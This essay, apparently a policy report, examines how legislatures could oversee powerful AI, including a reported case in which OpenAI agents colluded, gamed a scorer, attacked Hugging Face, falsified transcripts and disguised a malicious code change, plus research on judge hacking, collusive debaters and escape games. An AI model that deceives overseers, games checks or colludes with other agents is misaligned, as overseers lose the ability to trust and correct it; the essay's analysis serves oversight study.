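The law would probably not protect that employee. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy institute LawAI, explains that California's whistleblower rules cover people who report to the government, to the police or inside their own company, but not those who tell a private organisation or the press. Bullock doubts that they should, and a company could hardly keep secrets if every employee could choose an outside group to tell. But companies are now giving private evaluators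 work that a public agency's examiners might otherwise do. An employee therefore depends on the employer's permission to speak frankly to METR, but not to a government inspector.

### What can anyone compel?

The law required very little of this. Around the start of October, NPR found no law that required AI companies to use outside evaluators. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors should make qualified firms easier to find, but it doesn't by itself require companies to hire one.

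The European Union has stronger powers to demand information. Its AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it. However, the European Commission can order providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents, and can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers that refuse. These powers work well enough when a private company holds the information. If the executive controlled the system, an executive body would be inspecting its own branch of government, and members of parliament would still depend on that body to tell them what it found.

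On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with no legal force. The companies promised, among other things, to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, but Reuters noted that they didn't agree on how those reviews should work. By early November, the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept the promise.

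Investigators have some power to compel answers from individual companies. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the beginning of October as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. A subpoena can produce the internal records that briefings leave out, but investigators need some idea of what to ask for. California's subpoena came after months of news about OpenAI's rogue agents, some of which the public knew about only because OpenAI had decided to tell the people affected.

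## Can overseers use AI to find out what another AI did?

An AI company's records may be far too long for overseers to read themselves, but another AI system could read them. METR and Redwood Research tried this in the summer of 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face.

### What the Hugging Face investigators had to take on trust

OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with exercises in which an agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. This was impossible in an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs, which pushed agents towards cheating. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a place to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files there, most of them about ways to cheat, according to METR's *Brief independent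 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, do most of the reading. These AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

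About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on Sol itself. Nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to Sol. The investigators couldn't question that model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have made. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The most worrying mistake was in a write-up about an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The write-up never made clear that the agent had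 been deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI analyst to review it, that analyst suggested that the write-up might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change.

METR saw no sign that either analyst had meant to mislead. Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and this could explain the mistake. But METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied, and wasn't confident it would have caught a lie.

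This uncertainty affects one of the report's more reassuring findings, that the agents rarely tried to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. In a short summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, gives a malicious code change with a misleading description as an example of the worst attempts to deceive people. This is apparently the same episode that the AI analyst had played down. The team relied heavily on AI to search for such cases, so it may have missed others that the analysts had also played down.

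The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, and the investigators' AI classifiers missed some of these cases.

The investigators could check some questions with small samples. To estimate how complete their collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Rereading a random sample would soon expose a careless analyst. But an analyst that hid only something rare, like the 200 searches about opposition politicians in the surveillance example, would almost certainly pass this check.

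OpenAI also strongly influenced what the investigators examined. It agreed to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. These questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, which led them to expand and revise their report. OpenAI also let them use Sol at ten times the original rate and turned off safeguards that had hindered their work.

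OpenAI used its control helpfully here, but it was the same sort of control that the CIA had over the Senate's staff when it supplied them with both the documents and the search tool. Even some of the outside evidence about Sol had passed through OpenAI. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

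The investigation was still well worth doing. METR thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but three people would have needed far longer than six days to do the work by hand. Investigators will probably face the same choice again. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Embedded evaluators will have a similar amount of material to review.

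### Would another company's model do better?

It would be better to use an analyst that had nothing to do with the attack, such as a model from another company. But a second model adds little if models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, a problem researchers call correlated error.

Simply counting how often two models agree exaggerates how alike they are, because good models agree whenever both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of two-choice questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A fairer measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

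(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, the measure is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Zero would mean their mistakes were unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a refined version that also takes into account whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

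In one study, nine AI judges without an answer key marked the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arose because better models were also more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

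One judge model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, marked with an answer key, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. If a judge has learned the same falsehood as the model it is marking, it will mark that falsehood as correct.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They could not explain why, and they tested this only with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. The overlap within developers is a further reason not to have Sol judge another model from the same developer.

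The newest test, reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), used much stronger judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had to pick the better of two answers in pairs for which the researchers already had a trusted label. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, the second shares 8% of the first's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, it shares about 60% of them.

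Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the answer is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The same test gave these results for other panels:

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
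| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small models that anyone can download | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models from Google | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The six frontier models plus the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models made the panel's errors much more independent, because weak and strong models fail on different questions, but the majority vote was no more accurate than that of the three strong models alone. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a superintelligence with a varied group of weaker systems. The weaker systems might well make different errors from the superintelligence, but partly because they couldn't follow what it was doing.

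Using a different type of AI judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two made correlated errors. These might come from similar training, from judges reading instructions too literally, or from disagreement among the human markers who supplied the reference answers, but the data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

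Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. A committee could use log entries that its own staff had already investigated. But people would have to be able to settle these examples themselves, and the judges might share quite different mistakes about entries that no person could understand.

All of these studies are about honest mistakes. If a minister has ordered her system to hide the surveillance, a model from another company has received no such order and would have no special reason to help hide it. Using another company's model protects better against a minister's order than against blind spots that AI systems share, though it still can't find what the minister's system has left out of the logs.

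### Making two systems argue

An overseer could have two AI systems argue instead of taking a vote among several. In this method, called debate, the two systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and it is the best-known method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

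Suppose the committee asks whether the government's system searched for information about any of the twelve politicians in March. A debate might go like this:

1. One system is to argue that it did and the other that it did not. Each does well only if the judge sides with it.
2. The system arguing "yes" points to one log entry, a request for the location of a particular phone.
3. The system arguing "no" replies that the entry was a routine test with an invented number.
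4. The system arguing "yes" says that the phone company recorded a real request for a real customer at the same minute.
5. The committee's staff ask the phone company, and the committee decides.

The staff have looked at two records instead of searching 50 million, because the systems do the searching. The judge only has to settle the narrow point the systems still disagree on.

Debate favours the truth only if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. There is some reason to expect this. A false story about the log entry has to fit the phone company's record, the minister's briefing that morning and everything else that happened. The opponent needs to find only one record that doesn't fit. Each new excuse also gives the opponent another claim to check.

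Irving and colleagues gave a mathematical version of this argument. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation could use debate to answer questions in a class called PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe this class includes questions far too hard for such a judge to answer alone. But the proof assumes that both sides argue perfectly and that the judge gets the final, simple point right.

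A debater could learn which mistakes judges make and exploit them, which researchers call judge hacking. For example, if committee members tend to believe whoever makes the most factual claims, as participants did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, a dishonest system can win by making more claims than its opponent.

Long arguments cause a different problem, even for a judge who never makes a mistake. Suppose the dishonest system gives a 1,000-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong. The honest system has good evidence that the conclusion is false but can't find the error, and the dishonest system may not know where it is either. If the honest system has to challenge one step and picks at random, it will pick a sound step 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge, seeing the challenge fail, will probably side with the dishonest system.

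Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it could easily arise with a superintelligence. A judgement that some foreign plot threatened the election might rest on thousands of small inferences that each looked reasonable when the committee examined them. A newer version called prover-estimator debate tries to avoid this problem. One system breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the faulty one. *The Oversight Game* notes that this version works under certain mathematical conditions, which real political arguments might not meet.

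### What the debate experiments found

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates failed to help judges answer questions about long texts. Debate worked better in later experiments where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. In that setting, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges even more accurate.

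This result was encouraging because it suggested that persuasive AI might do less harm if an equally persuasive AI argued the other side. The setting also resembles that of a committee whose members haven't read the logs. But the researchers had the hidden text and knew it was genuine, while a committee might not know whether the logs are genuine. Another 2024 study found that, without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

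Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when an AI system becomes much more capable than its overseer. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to fool the other. They compared the models' general ability using Elo ratings from a public website where people vote on which model's answer they prefer. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven.

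They also allowed for supervision in stages. A trusted system checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks one that is stronger again. Every stage has to succeed, so four stages that each work 90% of the time would work together only 66% of the time. With the best number of stages for each game, they estimated these success rates across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
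| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Choose the debater who has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden fault that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated success rate at this gap was far higher than the rest, but barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates generally fell further as the gap grew.

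Engels and colleagues did find one hopeful pattern in debate, where more capable judges did better but more capable debaters were not noticeably better at fooling them. Perhaps a good enough judge could keep up for some time. However, the researchers had told the models to play deceptive roles in simplified games, and all of the models are now old. It is also unclear where a superintelligence would fall on a rating scale based on which chatbot answers people prefer.

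Carro and colleagues reported the newest results with human judges in October 2026. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two statements, one true and one false. In the main experiment, the participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. A comparison group instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, possibly the false one.

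After reading a debate, participants chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. Among those who had questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had deliberately recruited many people with false beliefs. If everyone in the debate group had guessed at random the second time, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points.

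Judging from the percentages, about 92 people were in the debate group. For a group that size, a 95% confidence interval around the final score runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the score expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance. I would therefore treat this as weak evidence that debate helps people correct false beliefs, and not as evidence that it makes them reliable judges.

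Combining people's answers seemed to help. When the researchers turned individual answers into small-group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Parliamentary committees already vote, but they usually discuss the evidence first, and members may vote with their party.

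Unlike human judges, AI judges often did not give more accurate answers after a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance, and a much smaller model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A committee short of time might want an AI system to judge the debates as well, but these results suggest that it should first test the system it plans to use.

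Carro and colleagues also found that panels of AI judges can go wrong when they discuss their answers. They told each judge what to believe about a subject, had it read a debate, and then let the judges confer. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Using different models therefore seems to help in a discussion, even though their errors are correlated.

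An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested debate on a more divisive subject, COVID-19. Participants with either mainstream or sceptical views on the disease judged factual claims about it. Debate again led to more accurate answers than a single adviser did. Mainstream participants' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when an adviser argued against what they already believed. A committee that hears only from the minister's system is in a similar position, because nobody equally capable is there to answer it.

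### Questions with no agreed answer

These experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure whether debate had helped. Some of the committee's questions have a right answer too, such as whether the system read the opposition aide's messages. But the committee may also need to decide whether reading them was a reasonable way to protect the election, and there is no established answer to check that judgment against.

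A debate could still be useful here, just as debates in parliament are. It might bring up a less intrusive option the minister had ignored, or show that her argument would justify watching anyone. But nobody could test whether members who had read such debates reached better decisions, so it would be hard to know how much to trust the method. Even the COVID-19 experiment doesn't help much, because its questions were about facts and people's answers were marked against the scientific consensus.

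The lack of an answer key also makes it harder to train honest debaters. Carro and colleagues describe recent attempts to use debate in training. In one study, the training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), gave the first evidence that debate training makes a model less likely to get a high score by cheating. In mathematics, researchers can detect when a debater is exploiting the judge by comparing the winning argument with the correct solution. They have no such solution when the question is whether some surveillance was reasonable, and a debater that has become more manipulative might win as often as one that has become more honest.

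### Debaters who answer to the same minister

Debate also needs two sides that are really trying to beat each other. In the October experiment, both debaters were copies of one model, which was not a problem because the researchers had given them opposite positions and wanted both to argue well.

A minister who commands both debaters could order one of them to lose. That debater would argue that the government had watched the politicians, but it would choose a weak piece of evidence and let its opponent explain it away. The debate would look fair to the committee. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, the committee would be listening to two advisers with the same bias, one of whom was pretending to have a different one.

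Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might work together to deceive a judge, but they did not study this possibility. They had in mind systems that would choose to cooperate, but obedient systems would do so if ordered. The Hugging Face attack suggests that some current systems may cooperate even without an order. OpenAI had set its agents to work separately, yet hundreds of them helped one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

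The committee could ask for a debater controlled by someone else, such as the opposition or an independent office. That debater would need to see the same records as the minister's system, because it can't point to a log entry it has never seen, and it would need to be good enough to understand them. Carro and colleagues report that another study from 2026 found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the minister had the only superintelligence, a weaker debater could still catch her system in a simple lie about a phone record, but it might be unable to answer an argument with a thousand steps.

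## Can a legislature build analysts of its own?

A committee that can't trust the minister's system could turn to an independent office. Congress has created several. Judging by their record, such an office needs access to the facts, experts who can understand them, and money that the party being overseen doesn't control. It also needs freedom to publish its findings and some protection from politicians who would like to abolish it.

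### How Congress got its own budget numbers

Until the mid-1970s Congress had no budget forecasts of its own. The president sent it a budget each year based on estimates from his staff at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and members who wanted to dispute what the country could afford had to use his figures. Congress found this intolerable under Richard Nixon, who refused to spend money that it had voted for programmes he disliked. In 1974 it passed a law that restricted such refusals and created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works only for Congress.

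CBO estimates the cost of a bill as the difference between two forecasts. If the government would spend $40 billion on housing over ten years under existing law and $52 billion under a new insulation bill, CBO puts the bill's cost at $12 billion. Suppose the president's staff put it at $7 billion because they expect fewer homeowners to apply. A committee can then ask why they expect that. Having both estimates is useful even if nobody yet knows which is right, because comparing them shows the committee which assumption to question.

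A few episodes suggest that estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) can constrain a president. In 1994 CBO concluded that Bill Clinton's health plan would add to the deficit for several years, although the White House had promised a reduction, and the plan failed that year. During the government shutdown of late 1995, Clinton agreed to work towards a balanced budget using CBO's assumptions, which were more pessimistic than his own. In 2017 CBO estimated that a bill to replace Barack Obama's health law would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade, and the effort failed in the Senate.

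The health plans had many other opponents and might have failed anyway. The 1995 case is better evidence, because a president accepted figures he would not have chosen, but he did so under pressure from a hostile Congress. In 2025 CBO estimated that Donald Trump's main tax and spending law would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans adopted a different way of counting that left out much of the cost, and the law passed. CBO's figures matter most when Congress's own rules tie consequences to them, and the majority can get around those rules.

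A president can also respond with his own figures. Richardson (2019), in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, describes how the White House and some members of Congress attacked CBO's numbers during the 2017 debate and suggested that the health department produce a competing estimate. Richardson saw this as a sign that CBO was losing its status as the final authority.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has an easier job than an office checking a superintelligence would. The law lets it ask agencies for data, and much of what it needs, such as tax receipts and the number of people claiming a benefit, is public or routinely collected. Outside economists can redo its calculations and eventually compare its forecasts with what happened. A committee investigating secret surveillance has none of these advantages.

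### The rise and fall of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress also wanted independent advice on science, so in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence before it closed in 1995. At closing it had about 140 permanent staff and cost $22 million a year, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's money.

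The head of a congressional committee would request a major report, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators had to approve it. The staff mostly gathered what was already known, including from people with a stake in the answer, rather than doing original research. They worked out which disputes the evidence could settle, then described the options open to Congress and the drawbacks of each, usually without recommending one. The requesting committee received the full report, and any member could get a summary.

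The New Republic's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* gives an example from 1980, when Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers put tiny markers, called taggants, into explosives so that police could trace a bomb after it went off. The manufacturers claimed that this would be expensive and wouldn't work. OTA found that taggants could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost. Congress decided against requiring them, as the manufacturers had wanted, but it didn't have to rely on the manufacturers' claims to make that decision.

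In a second case, the Reagan administration wanted in 1983 to use lie detectors more widely to find out who was leaking secrets. OTA concluded that the machines could detect stress but couldn't reliably tell whether lying or anxiety about something else had caused it. Congress suspended the expansion while it considered the evidence, and later drew on OTA's findings when it restricted private employers' use of lie detectors.

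This is encouraging, but OTA was assessing whether a technology worked in general, which other people had already studied. The committee in the surveillance example needs to know whether one government system read twelve politicians' messages between particular dates, and it can't learn that from scientific literature. An office like OTA could tell the committee what such a system can do, what records it should leave, and which of the minister's excuses are technically absurd, but somebody else would still have to get the records.

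In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half found OTA very useful and none found it useless, according to The New Republic. Two think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, concluded in 1993 that members of both parties considered it highly credible. Critics complained that its reports could take a year or two, and that Congress had sometimes voted by then.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and the new House speaker, Newt Gingrich, led the effort to close the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), an article in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, attributes the closure to hostility to independent expertise. The New Republic puts more weight on a rush to cut spending, and quotes a Republican congressman, Amo Houghton, who lamented the loss. Whichever motive mattered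 more, OTA was easy to close because Congress only had to stop its funding. The law that created OTA stayed in place, and the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2019) could therefore present its bill to revive OTA as an improvement to an existing statute.

The office's reports remained useful after it closed. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, legislators at a hearing relied on a 1993 OTA report that had estimated how many people an anthrax attack on Washington could kill. But a closed office can't write new reports, and its old ones would be of little use on a technology that changes every few months.

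### Who does this work now?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a 49-person science and technology team in 2019 to take on the mission of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Takano (2024), the same congressman, summarised a 2019 review for Congress in a statement to a House subcommittee. The review found that the technology work of GAO and the Congressional Research Service left gaps in informal consultation, short and medium-length reports, contacts with outside experts, and early identification of new technologies. It recommended both strengthening the existing bodies and creating a new advisory office. By the time of Takano's statement, Congress had strengthened the existing bodies but had not created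 the office.

A 2022 opinion article in The Hill, *FTX crash illustrates Congress’s weakness on tech. Here’s a solution*, complained more harshly that science would always come second in an agency built around audits and investigations. It counted only five GAO reports focused on AI up to that point. The objection is reasonable when the job is advising Congress on a new law. But a committee that wants to know what a minister did with her system needs investigators, and GAO's habits would suit that task better than OTA's. GAO also has a legal right to see agencies' records and can sue to get them, but the law makes an exception for foreign intelligence, where a government might well put its most powerful system.

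Some other countries kept their equivalents of OTA. Germany's parliament has had an Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) since 1990, and a research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract. Transformer notes that Germany was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) dates from 1989 and is best known for briefings of about four pages, short enough that a busy member might read them.

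These offices show that a parliament can keep a small technical staff for decades without the majority shutting it down. The German arrangement may help, because the analysts work for a research institute and could find other work there if parliament ended the contract. But both offices mainly explain technologies and were not designed to discover what a ministry is hiding, so they might have survived partly because they seldom embarrass a government.

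### Reports that skip the White House

A legislature can also get facts from the executive's own experts, provided the experts' superiors don't edit what they say first. In the United States, agencies normally clear their reports, testimony and budget requests with the White House's Office of Management and Budget before sending them to Congress. This lets the president keep the government's position consistent and influence what Congress hears.

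Congress has made exceptions. Richardson collected what he calls independent-reporting requirements, laws that forbid an agency from seeking clearance from OMB or others in the executive branch before it informs Congress. Some cover a single report or piece of testimony, while others cover everything an agency tells Congress about its budget or proposed laws. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates financial derivatives, used such a right for the 2018 financial year, when its budget request differed from the president's request for it.

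Richardson prefers these reporting laws to some alternatives. A subpoena usually comes after something has gone wrong, whereas a reporting requirement produces information before a decision, year after year, and costs Congress almost nothing. He doubts that Congress would pay for more staff. Adjusted for inflation, the budget for the whole legislative branch was lower in 2017 than in 2007.

The constitutional objection is that the American president holds executive power and is supposed to supervise the officials under him, so Congress takes away part of that supervision if it can order an official to report without his approval. The Constitution also lets the president decide which measures to recommend to Congress, and an agency that must send its own proposals could contradict him. Justice Department lawyers have made versions of this argument for decades. Richardson accepts that there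 are limits but concludes that Congress could use such requirements far more widely under current law.

The objection seems much stronger when an agency has to send Congress policy advice than when it has to send test results. A president has a good claim to decide what his administration recommends, but it is harder to see why he should be able to change a measurement. Congress could, for example, require CAISI, the government's testing centre, to send the findings of every model evaluation to Congress and the White House at the same time.

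The requirement would help less once the executive relied on an obedient superintelligence. Suppose a law made the interior ministry's privacy officer report to parliament each year without the minister's clearance. If the officer could learn what the system had been doing only by asking it, the minister could decide what it told him. His report would reach parliament uncensored, but it would repeat the answers she had chosen. Such a law is therefore useful only while officials can find things out for themselves. A president may also be able to dismiss an official who reports something unwelcome.

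### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals to strengthen Congress appeared in the autumn of 2026, as the public warnings from AI researchers and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic alarmed its members.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a special panel drawn from both chambers, mainly because of the risk that AI systems will automate AI research. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that two senators had already written to party leaders asking for a select committee in the Senate alone, Ruben Gallego on 9 September and Ben Ray Luján on 24 September. Luján's committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the work of other committees. His letter didn't specify its members or its exact jurisdiction. A select committee gets its powers from the resolution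 that creates it, so the wording would determine whether such a panel could demand documents.

*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) instead proposes bringing in people from outside Congress. Zoë Baird, a former senior counsellor at the Commerce Department, wants a commission of committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, public-interest groups and companies, including AI developers. It would make its first report within six months. One of its four questions would be how developers, agencies and allied governments should share information so that regulators can see risks early. Baird cites the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks as a precedent. That commission had subpoena power and a professional staff, but she doesn't mention either for hers. Her commission would design a system of oversight but wouldn't do the overseeing itself.

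A separate bill by Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds shows what such a commission might look like. According to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*, ten members of Congress would choose further members, and the commission would report after seven months and again after thirteen. But the commission would deal mostly with AI's effects on work.

Moran would rebuild the old technology office, and on 29 October four House Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to do so. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, a bipartisan board of legislators would again set priorities and approve major assessments, and the office would have to publish completed ones. Any member could also ask for technical help without the board's approval and get an answer within 14 days, which addresses the old complaint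 that the office was slow. The office could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year.

The bill doesn't specify funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* gives $6 million as the most recent amount requested. At roughly $315,000 per employee, OTA's cost in today's money, that would pay for about 19 people. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's who has long argued for reviving OTA, told Transformer that an equivalent office would now need closer to $100 million, which would pay for more than 300 people.

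Fellowships such as TechCongress and Horizon already exist and are the cheapest option. Fellows can start work immediately, but they leave when the fellowship ends, and the member they advise decides whether anyone else sees their work.

| Proposal | Access | Expertise | Money | Freedom to publish | Protection from abolition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint select committee | Good if it gets subpoena power | Depends on its staff | Congress decides | Good, except for secrets | Weak, since leaders can let it lapse |
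| Baird's commission | Unclear without subpoena power | Good, partly from developers | Unclear | Good | Temporary by design |
| Revived technology office | Good for research, doubtful for secrets | Good, partly on one-year terms | $6 million at the last request | Good, with a duty to publish | Weak, since Congress can stop the money again |
| Fellowships | Whatever the host office can see | Good but short-lived | Private and industry donors | The host decides | Depends on the donors |
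| Independent reporting | Whatever the agency knows | The agency's own | Very little needed | Good towards Congress | Fairly good, unless a court strikes it down |

In the surveillance example, a joint committee with subpoena power would have the best chance of getting the minister's orders and the system's logs, but it might not understand them. The technology office would be better able to understand them but would have less chance of getting them. The two would therefore be more useful working together, as long as the office's analysts had security clearances and the committee let them see what it obtained.

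### Duplication, pay, partisanship and capture

Critics of a new committee or office often point out that others already do the work. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee in 2026, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Luján replied that a select committee would "complement, not displace" them, because AI affects everything from biotechnology to financial markets and no existing committee covers all of it. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted both a joint committee and stronger existing ones, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). The bill to revive the technology office would require the office to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service.

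Duplication wastes effort when several committees ask for the same briefing. Slate's *Congress Is Not Set Up to Rein In Big Tech* (2023) counted at least ten hearings on AI in about three months, across eight committees and subcommittees, and described the result as a mess. But some overlap is useful in oversight. If GAO's auditors and a separate technology office examined the same records and reached different conclusions, the committee would know to investigate further.

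Pay is a harder problem. AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match. Slate blamed pay and hiring caps, among other things, for the loss of nearly 45% of the House science committee's staff between 1994 and 2016. Kosar answers that Congress only needs people who know far more than the average legislator, not people at the cutting edge. This is probably right for writing laws about today's AI, but it is less convincing for checking a superintelligence, whose reasoning even the best-paid experts might not follow. Britain has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay, so a government can pay more when it wants to. But the institute belongs to the executive, so a similar exemption for parliament's analysts would do more for oversight.

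Supporters of OTA want to avoid another partisan fight over it. The new bill would require the board to balance its assessments between the two parties' requests as far as practicable, and the director to publish figures on this every year. Balancing the requests can't ensure that both parties like the conclusions. A politically balanced board could also deadlock over whether to examine something that embarrasses the president. Individual members' right to technical help may therefore matter more than the board. A minority member could ask whether the minister's explanation of a log entry was plausible and get an answer in two weeks, even if the majority didn't want one.

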